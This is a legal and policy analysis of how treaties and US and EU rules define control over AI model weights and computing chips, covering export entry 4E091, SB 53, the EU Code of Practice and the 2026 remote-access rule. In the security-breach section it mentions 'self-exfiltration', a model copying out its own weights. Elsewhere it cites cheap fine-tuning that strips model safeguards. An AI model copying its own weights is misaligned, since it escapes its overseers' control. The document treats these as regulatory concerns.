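| States that have joined | 2025 draft: declaring the chips | 2025 draft: stopping the run | 2023 draft: prohibiting the system |
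|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | Y | Y, possibly X and Z | X, Y and Z |
| X and Z | Nobody | Possibly X or Z, possibly nobody | X and Z |
| Y | Y | Y | Y |

Scher and colleagues rely on other articles to deal with states that haven't joined. Article VI creates a presumption against selling them AI chips, so state Y should have trouble obtaining the cluster. If Y obtains one anyway, Article XII permits members to sabotage or even bomb the cluster as a last resort. Scher and colleagues would let customers in outside states rent chips inside member states, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, though they mention banning such rentals as an option.

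As written, the 2023 draft has no such gap. Even if state Y is outside the treaty, state Z must prohibit its customer from possessing or using the finished model, and state X must prohibit the company from developing it. But the draft doesn't specify how far the ban extends, so state X could argue that a treaty can't oblige it to police a foreign subsidiary, and a court might well agree. The reporting duty is even vaguer, since X and Y could each regard the cluster as the other's to report.

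When a treaty binds several states over the same cluster, each may leave the work to the others, so the treaty should assign the tasks, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for weapons at a foreign base. State Y is best placed to declare the cluster and admit inspectors. State X can restrain its companies and the subsidiaries they control, and state Z can forbid people on its territory from ordering illegal runs.

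Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft already does something similar for research, forbidding states to assist banned research by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. Their commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Repeating Article VIII's list of prohibited assistance in Article IV would close most of the gap for training runs.

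### Counting chips when nobody can count copies

The main objection to modelling an AI treaty on the NPT is that inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by measuring it, but can't detect stolen model weights this way. If a plant declares 100 kilograms of fissile material and inspectors find 95, they know something is wrong. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspection of the declared copy would find nothing missing, and the undeclared copy could be on a disk in any country.

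Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using published weights, but feasible to prevent large modifications, because these require many chips. An agreement should therefore focus on controlling chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also reports the argument that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

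The concentration of the AI chip supply chain supports the argument. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for those chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The accounting rules in the 2025 draft resemble those for nuclear material. Under the draft, states must notify the Technical Body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

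Small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The threshold in their draft treaty is 16. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To offset this, the threshold would have to fall below one H100 within three years, which would bring ordinary computers under the treaty. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, a much more intrusive measure than counting chips.

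A treaty based on chips is thus a reasonable way to stop new training, but it does little about models that are already dangerous. The researchers concede that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well. In 2025 they judged that it was not obvious that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since. Negotiators who no longer accept that judgement would have to specify which models people may run on declared chips. To do that, they would need a definition of a covered model, which the draft lacks.

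## Defining control over model weights

Control over model weights consists of the power to use them and the power to exclude others from using them. A thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's file in place, so the developer loses only the power to exclude. A definition that mentions only use would therefore treat the developer as still in full control, even if thousands of other people were running the model.

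### Six powers over one file

Use and exclusion break down further into the powers to read, copy, run, modify, delete and decrypt the file. Reading matters most, because anyone who can read the whole file can copy it, and can then run, alter or publish the copy without touching the original. A contract that lets a customer read the weights but not copy them relies entirely on the customer's honesty. Deleting is the weakest power, because it removes only the copies that somebody can find.

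Encryption makes it possible to divide these powers between companies. It scrambles the file so that nobody can use it without a key, which is a short secret number. Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights with a cloud company abroad, keeps the key at home, and sells access to the model from its own servers:

| Power | Cloud company (file, no key) | Developer (key) | Customer (access only) |
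|---|---|---|---|
| Read | No | Yes | No |
| Copy | Only the scrambled file | Yes | No |
| Run | No | Yes | Only by sending requests |
| Modify | Can damage the file, but not change the model usefully | Yes | No |
| Delete | Yes, the copies it holds | Yes, by destroying the key | No |
| Decrypt | No | Yes | No |

A cloud company that stores model weights it cannot run has custody of the file, but it can do little more than keep or lose it. A definition of control based on possession or location would make that company, or the country it is in, responsible for a model that nobody there can run.

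This division lasts only while the file is in storage. Chips need the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and on an ordinary server an administrator with enough privileges could copy them. Some processors can shield their memory even from the machine's operator, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists such hardware among the defences against model extraction. A drafter deciding whether a host controls the weights should therefore ask whether the host can read them while the model is running.

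US export law already treats a decryption key separately from the encrypted file. Under section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Section 734.19 requires permission to send the key whenever sending the technology would require it, if the sender knows that the key will release the technology. This is a good model for weights. In the earlier example of encrypted weights on an ally's servers, the transfer would happen when the state sent the key.

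Yet another company may hold the key. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recognises that different parties may own a data centre, own its chips, guard the building, provide "logical security" (the accounts, passwords and keys) and use the computing power. It requires the owner of the chips to apply for authorisation and identify the others. That is reasonable for chips, but for weights, whoever manages the keys should apply.

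### What classification 4E091 covered

Only one US rule has put model weights on the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It defined parameters as every value learned in training. Exporting them to any country required a licence unless an exception applied.

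The agency chose computation as a proxy for ability. It reasoned that more computation generally produces a better model, and that weaker models were already stored all over the world. This formal test is easy for developers to apply because they set a computing budget before they start training. For a simple network, the rule supplied a formula of six operations per parameter for each piece of training data. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of text.

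However, such a number goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If this is right, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 10²⁵, far below the threshold.

The entry excluded published weights. It also excluded private weights if training the model had taken less computation than matching the best published model would take with the most efficient published methods. The agency reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. As a result, a Chinese company could have taken an American rival's weights off the list by publishing a stronger model. The reasoning is sound, but the exclusion meant that applying the rule required a judgement about which published model was best, as well as a count of computation. Developers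 could rely on official guidance or ask the agency to classify their model.

A model built on published weights stayed off the list unless its further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. This was poorly drafted, because the entry contained both a Note 2 and a Technical Note 2, and the rule's preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵. The reference was probably to the note on the best published model, since the technical note contains no total. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, anyone could have added up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training without the new model being listed. A model built on private, listed weights had no such allowance, and its count included all the earlier training, so fine-tuning could not take it off the list.

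### Weights made abroad, and the duties of cloud hosts

The rule also claimed jurisdiction over weights that had never been in the United States. It treated a data centre as a plant that manufactures weights and the chips as major components of that plant. If a company anywhere trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to US export rules, those rules covered the weights too. A note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, extends this to weights that were later fine-tuned or quantised (stored less precisely to make the file smaller).

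A Brazilian company that had trained such a model in Brazil on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in Argentina, and the agency would have refused it by default. A French company could have kept the same weights in Brazil without a licence if the building met the security conditions, because France was one of 18 favoured partners. The difference depended on where each company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, regardless of who could read the weights.

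The rule placed fewer restrictions on staff access. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule waived the licence requirement for people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. An engineer from a country outside that group could therefore work directly with the weights at an American laboratory, although the laboratory could not send them to the engineer's home country without a licence.

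A cloud host that helped to train a listed model for a company based outside the partner countries had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the host had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A host that ignored this duty risked liability for aiding a violation. The duty suits hosts because they can ask what a customer's files are for, even though they may be unable to read them.

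Data centres that wanted a special authorisation to receive large numbers of chips had to protect weights more directly. They had to store listed weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every interface with access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let somebody extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions such as answering prompts. For a hypothetical one-terabyte file, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. This is a rare attempt to quantify the power to exclude, and it is useful because an inspector can measure the rate.

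### What remains after the repeal

Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the month its main duties were to begin, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, mainly about remote use of chips, removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026. The new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

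US export law therefore no longer has an entry specifically for weights. Unpublished weights probably still fall under the general restrictions, which cover even unlisted technology. An exporter would need a licence to send them to an embargoed country or to many companies on the Entity List, or for uses such as building weapons of mass destruction. But 4E091 had settled that weights were "technology", since the letter E marks technology entries. Without that entry, lawyers must argue the point from the general definition, which a Lawfare article summarises as information necessary for developing or using the items that the regulations cover.

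The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The Harvard Law Review blog identifies the letter as an "is informed" requirement under Part 744 of the regulations. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The letter also raised the question of whether answering a prompt is an export. A letter is quick and can be precise, but it binds only its recipient and gives other developers no definition to follow. The only American definition of controlled weights now available to borrow is the repealed one, and its reference to Note 2 needs correcting before use.

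### Which breaches of security count

Export rules concern where weights go and who receives them. Other laws require developers to protect weights wherever they are, and those laws have to define what counts as a breach.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, almost the same threshold as 4E091. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Smaller developers don't need a framework, but all developers of covered models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating (copying out) weights without authorisation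 counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Developers of the most capable models can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity. Its security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Like 4E091, the commitment exempts models less capable than one that anybody can download. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The Code lists these breaches separately from deaths and serious harm, and expressly includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights.

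California's framework clause covers altering or transferring weights but not merely accessing them, so it does not cover an intruder who reads part of the file and takes nothing. The Code's commitment mentions access but not alteration, although anyone who alters weights without permission has normally accessed them first.

Suppose an employee copies a company's best model onto a private drive and sells it to a foreign buyer. Under the Code, the company must report the theft within five days of learning of it. SB 53 requires no report until someone is hurt, and the company would then have to connect the injury to a copy it can no longer monitor. 4E091 would have made the sale an unlicensed export by the employee, but would not have applied to a copy that stayed on the drive in California.

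Exfiltration should be reportable even if it has not yet caused harm. The police might still find the stolen drive in the first days after a theft, but only if they are told about it. A harm requirement is more defensible for access and alteration. Without it, a developer might have to report every employee who opened a folder by mistake, and officials would soon stop reading the reports. A better clause would require developers to report exfiltration as soon as they discover it, and to report access or alteration if the intruder could have copied the weights or changed how the model behaves for users.

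### When the developer publishes

The developer's power to exclude others ends when it publishes the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from this loss of control to decide where export controls can still work. The security duties also end then. SB 53's framework clause covers only "unreleased" weights, and the Code's protections last until the weights are available for public download or the developer has securely deleted them. The US export regulations don't cover published technology, so under the AI Diffusion Rule, sending a listed model to one company in Argentina would have required a licence, but publishing its weights would not.

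It can be unclear whether leaked weights count as published. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The guidelines for data centres in the AI Diffusion Rule exempted "intentional publication", while the entry for weights referred to the general definition of "published". If a leak counts as publication, a thief can end every restriction by uploading the file. If it doesn't, thousands of people who later download and share the file may be exporting a controlled item without knowing it. A drafter can provide that a leak frees later downloaders from the licence requirement but does not end the developer's duty to report the breach and help contain it.

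People disagree about whether a developer's responsibility should end when its control does. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged in January 2025 that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups can study the safety of open models, and small companies have built some of the leading translation tools on them. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation. Gomes adds that many countries lack the chips to train their own models, and that restrictions would push their users towards unsupervised channels.

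The opposing argument is that publishers still have complete control when they make the irreversible choice to release a model's weights. A writer on Tech Policy Press wants mandatory safety reviews to cover open-weight models, with a ban on dangerous models that fail. The writer also argues that users' ability to remove safeguards is no reason to leave them out.

The law can hold publishers of model weights responsible after they lose control of the copies, if it separates the duties that require continuing control from those that don't. Requiring a publisher to recall or correct every copy would be pointless, but the publisher can test the model before release, disclose the results, and warn the public about flaws it discovers later. The law can also base liability for harm on the decision to publish, as it does when a manufacturer sells a dangerous product and no longer controls it.

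How far that liability should extend depends on what the publisher could foresee. Gomes cites experiments in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. Removing safeguards is so cheap that any publisher should expect it, so a test before release should measure what the model can do without them. Gomes points out that the same attack worked on a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. That is a fair objection to treating open weights as uniquely dangerous, but the developer of a closed model can cancel the attacker's account.

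EU law leaves publishers of model weights with some responsibility. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, excludes free and open-source software only if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights as part of its business may therefore be liable.

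Requiring a licence to publish weights would be harder to defend than imposing liability, at least in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. National restrictions also affect only a country's own publishers. According to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the day after the June letter to Anthropic and advertised its availability across borders. This is a good reason not to expect much from a ban in one country, but a weaker argument against liability, since a company can be held responsible for its own decision regardless of what its competitors publish.

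### Derived models and distillation

A definition of controlled weights must also cover files derived from them. If it covers only the exact file, a thief can escape it by changing a single number. Thresholds based on computation miss the most worrying changes, because removing safeguards takes almost no computation. Gomes criticises EU guidance on this ground, because under it only someone who modifies a model significantly takes on a provider's duties. The simplest solution for transfer controls is to cover any weights derived from controlled weights by training, merging or compression, however small the change. The law can still use a computation threshold to decide who takes on new duties.

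Distillation is a greater problem, because it can pass on much of a model's ability without moving any weights. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The strong model's owner still has exclusive control of that model's weights, so none of the six powers has passed to the developer.

4E091 partly addressed this problem. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the model's total. If that other model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a small model with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, and 40 percent of that training used the private outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The small model's total would exceed 2 × 10²⁶,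 so it would need a licence too. Taking the outputs from several versions of the closed model would not have avoided the rule, because the versions counted as one model.

At 9 percent, however, the rule would not have covered the small model, nor would it have if somebody had published the outputs first. The method also depended on honest records, since officials can't reliably tell from a file of weights which data produced it. It worked best against companies already inclined to comply. If a foreign laboratory distilled an American model at home, the new weights would already be in the country the rule was meant to keep them out of.

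Limits designed to stop the theft of weights don't stop distillation, because a training set can be far smaller than the model. At 63 kilobytes per second, extracting a one-terabyte file takes six months, but a customer could collect four gigabytes of answers, or roughly 700 million words, in under 18 hours. An article on Just Security argues more broadly that a model's outputs are a separate security problem, whatever restrictions apply to its weights.

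Defining "control over weights" to include distillation would make the term less useful, since it would suggest that a developer had lost its weights when nobody had taken them. A separate clause could instead require hosts to look for customers collecting outputs in bulk to train a competing model. Hosts are well placed to do this because they can compare requests across accounts. They will still make mistakes, because a company generating thousands of practice questions for its staff may look much like a rival building a training set.

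## Defining control over compute

A chip can be in only one place at a time, so it is usually easier to tell who holds a chip than who holds a copy of a model's weights. But once the holder rents out the chip's capacity, knowing who holds it is not enough to know who benefits from it. American officials first applied a test based on where the chip was. They then added a test of who owned the company buying it, and since 19 November 2026 they have also applied a test of who uses its capacity.

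Suppose a Japanese company buys 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre in Osaka and rents 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The chips have a Japanese owner and stay in Japan, where American suppliers can normally send them without a licence, but most of the computing is for the Chinese group. The three tests produce different results for this deal.

### When selling capacity was not an export

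In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

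Under this advice, the only export in the Osaka deal is the shipment of the chips to Japan. The rental is not an export, whoever the customer is. BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. Foreigners could use a program on an American server if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The advice follows the wording of the regulations closely, since they restrict items and an hour of processing time isn't an item. It works badly for AI because a company training a model needs to use chips for a few months and has little reason to care who owns them.

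### Headquarters and ultimate parents

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if the chips were "to or for" a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also applied if the company's ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. In this section, "covered companies" means companies of either kind.

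Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop firms from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. If the Singapore subsidiary had tried to buy the 800 chips itself, the seller would have needed a licence, even for delivery to Osaka.

This formal test depends on where the company at the top of a corporate group has its head office, whereas the sanctions rules depend on a particular ownership percentage. A seller can often find out the head office's location in an afternoon. But a group can easily avoid the test if it can move its head office, or spin off a company and keep a large minority stake in it.

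The test became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licensing system and exporters could not be sure that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a source in the chip supply chain said hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already told the company about the requirement in a letter.

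The guidance concerned sales. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, data centres could keep using chips that had already arrived, and suppliers could keep servicing them.

The guidance also did not clearly settle the Osaka deal, in which a Japanese company buys the chips and a covered company rents them, because the answer depends on whether those chips are "for" the Chinese group. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover rentals. The older cloud advice suggested that they were outside the rule. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The article attributes this to data centres that served Chinese customers, and probably to smuggling as well.

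### Remote users as a condition of a licence

In January 2026 BIS regulated remote use in a more limited way, through licence conditions. A new rule set out what exporters had to show before BIS would license certain advanced chips for China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must check its customers rigorously to "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

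The headquarters test thus moved from the buyer to the user. The legal basis is fairly secure, because an applicant accepts the condition in return for permission to ship hardware, and BIS doesn't have to argue that renting out capacity is an export. But a licence condition binds only those who need a licence, and the Japanese company's supplier did not appear to need one.

### What section 744.24 covers

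The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes most of that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the Bureau is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. Its main provision is a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a group. None of the usual licence exceptions applies, and BIS decides each application on its merits. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule sets no minimum for American content, so a supplier can't avoid it by building American chips into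 a foreign-made machine.

The words "to or for" cover indirect access. If the Japanese company rented the 800 chips to an Australian reseller, which then rented them to the Chinese group, the capacity would still count (National Law Review, 2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone uses the capacity to train models for covered companies. A Canadian firm that trained a model in Osaka for a Chinese client could therefore bring the data centre within the rule, even if nobody in China had ever logged in.

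**Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the capacity at separate sites if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if they are linked only digitally. If the Japanese company moved 400 of the rented chips to Nagoya and ran the two sites as one system, the total would still be 800. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves covered companies from the rest.

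Counting linked sites together is sensible, since a customer can use them for one large training run. But the count covers the chips at a data centre and any sites linked to it, not all the chips a customer rents. A Chinese group could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without putting any of the operators over the threshold. If the group then ran one job across all ten, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

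**Changes of use.** Suppose all the Japanese company's customers are Japanese when the chips arrive, and the Chinese group becomes a customer a year later. Although the chips haven't moved, BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, which needs its own licence. This applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in importing them. WilmerHale adds that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

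Under the preamble, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must apply. These may be three different companies, and the list doesn't rank them. A financing vehicle like Compute SPV is an owner, but it may never learn who a lessee's customers are. A clause modelled on this one should name the operator first, because the operator signs the contract with the new customer and can refuse that customer.

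**Data centres in the United States.** Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the section doesn't cover chips in an American data centre, because they have undergone none of these. Under this section, the Chinese group could rent the same 800 chips in Oregon without anyone needing a licence. Who uses the chips therefore matters only if their location brings them under the rule.

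### A title without a definition

The rule's title refers to "remote access", but WilmerHale notes that the text never defines it. The trigger refers only to "access", which leaves at least one common arrangement unclear. Cloud customers often reserve some chips and can use more when they are busy. If the Chinese group reserves 500 chips, uses 400 on an average day and may use up to 1,000, the capacity it has access to could be any of the three numbers, and only 1,000 is above the threshold.

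The highest is probably the best reading, since a customer can have access to something without using it. A drafter can remove the doubt by defining access as the largest capacity the customer may use at one time under its contract. The operator can find that number in the contract in advance, and the customer can't lower it by keeping some chips idle before an inspection.

### Working out the two thresholds

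*BIS Buys a New Toaster* gives an H100 a TPP of 15,832. At that figure, 757 chips total 11,984,824, which is under the threshold, and 758 total 12,000,656, which is over it. Rounding can change the result. Nvidia's 16-bit speed, rounded to 989 trillion operations a second and multiplied by 16 bits, gives 15,824 per chip, and it then takes 759 chips to cross the threshold. With the 2025 draft treaty's figure of 15,840, it takes 758. A careful operator would stop at 757, and a regulator could remove the uncertainty by publishing an official TPP for each common chip.

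It takes fewer chips to cross the threshold with newer hardware, 334 of Nvidia's B200 or 223 of its B300. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, though that allowance was based on shipments to the customer and the new threshold is based on access.

A covered company can still train large models abroad without exceeding the threshold, but more slowly. At half their maximum 8-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about two months to perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train DeepSeek-R1. TPP also measures only speed, not how long the chips are used. A customer with 750 H100s for two years gets 50% more computing than a customer with 1,000 for one year, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

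WilmerHale reads the threshold as applying to the combined total that covered companies receive. Two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would then cross it together, even if they were unrelated rivals. This disadvantages the later customer, but it prevents a group from avoiding the threshold by splitting its order among subsidiaries.

A separate test in section 744.23 has no volume threshold. BIS now reads its 2023 restrictions as already covering chips for a data centre where a covered company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". The two tests often disagree:

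| H100s that one covered company rents | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP | More than half? | More than 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 of 1,000 | 50.1% | 7.9 million | Yes | No |
| 800 of 10,000 | 8% | 12.7 million | No | Yes |
| 800 of 1,000 (the Osaka deal) | 80% | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 700 of 10,000 | 7% | 11.1 million | No | No |

The share test is a reasonable way to decide who a data centre is for. If one customer uses nearly all of it, delivering chips to the building is much like delivering them to that customer. But the test is a poor measure of danger, since 6 chips out of 10 would apparently meet it and 4,000 out of 10,000 would not. It is also easy to avoid near the threshold. In the first row, the operator could reduce the covered company's share to exactly half by adding two chips for other customers.

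The volume test better suits the stated purpose of keeping covered companies from training advanced models on American chips. But like other computing thresholds, it will need revising as a test based on a share will not.

### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

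In a note to the new section, BIS says it expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers and be able to hand it over. If the data centre refuses, or can't provide enough to verify compliance, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. If the Osaka company orders another 200 chips but declines to identify its largest tenant because the contract is confidential, the supplier must persuade the company to disclose the tenant's parent, find out some other way, or apply for a licence.

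This puts the burden of proof on a party that starts with little information. It is still defensible, because before a sale the supplier can withhold the chips, and few data centres can do without them. After the sale the supplier loses most of that leverage, so a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that any later change to a restricted use needs permission. The warning also makes it hard for the recipient to claim ignorance if it later signs a Chinese customer.

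The licence requirement applies only if a data centre's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or one of the other listed countries. But suppliers must find out whether people or companies in those places directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the preamble justifies this check on the grounds that companies might otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

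Suppose the Chinese group sells 60 percent of its Singapore subsidiary to local investors and keeps 40 percent and a veto over the budget. The checks should reveal both the stake and the veto. But the subsidiary is headquartered in Singapore, and a 40 percent holder is probably not its ultimate parent, so it isn't clear that a licence is required. The law firm Jones Day describes the licence trigger as covering companies "owned or controlled" from the listed countries, which is broader than the wording in BIS's preamble. A drafter should decide which version is meant before copying the test. The simplest correction is to use the same words for what a supplier must check and for what requires a licence.

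Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. An operator can include such a right in future contracts, but under an existing contract without one, it has to rely on the customer's goodwill.

### The exception for recommender systems

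The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides the capacity only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos in an app. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The supplier also has to report the arrangement to BIS.

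This is the most functional part of the rule, since the same customer using the same chips can be inside or outside it depending on which program is running. An operator that rents out bare machines may be unable to see what is running. If the Chinese group used the chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, it would lose the exception, but the operator might notice only that the chips were busy at night. The exception would be safer if it also required the customer to let the operator or an auditor check what the chips are doing.

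### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline is not enough, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how quickly BIS decides.

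WilmerHale finds two gaps in this provision. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS apparently means the 12 million threshold. It also doesn't specify which prohibition an existing data centre would violate by continuing as before. The threat of future restrictions may still work, because an operator that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its other customers too.

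The provision is also hard to reconcile with BIS's account of its earlier rules. On the share test, BIS maintains that the 2023 restrictions have always covered rentals, and it advises companies that violated them to disclose this voluntarily. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calls this retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. The Osaka company, which rents 80 percent of its chips to one covered company, seems to have 90 days to get a licence for an arrangement that, according to BIS, has required one from the start.

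BIS can reasonably answer that the word "for" was in the 2023 text and that a data centre working mainly for one customer is an obvious case of it. But the older advice on cloud services was still in circulation, and BIS let a large rental business grow in South-East Asia before it published its reading. A company that relied on the advice has a good case for leniency, at least for contracts it signed before November 2026.

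### Whether BIS had the power

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because it regulates both chip exports and a service that foreign companies provide abroad. The critics' best evidence is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as extending the 2018 act so that the government could restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technology through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, which had some support from both parties but has not become law.

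An unpassed bill is usually weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators often propose bills just to remove a doubt. BIS's support for this bill is harder to dismiss, because an agency has less reason to campaign for a power it already has. A challenger could cite that support and the cloud advice to argue that BIS long understood its authority more narrowly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new rule on remote access to advanced chips a "logical extension of existing controls" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips for covered companies, and the rule restricts those companies' remote use of the same chips. BIS presents it as a way to stop companies from circumventing restrictions on physical shipments. The announcement also states that the Treasury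 and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. A supplier that sends chips to Osaka is exporting hardware, and export law has long restricted hardware based on how the recipient will use it. The case is reasonably good when the use changes later, because section 734.16 of the regulations already defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. A challenger would have to argue that the Japanese company remains the end user of its chips when it rents out their capacity, and the cloud advice gives that argument some support.

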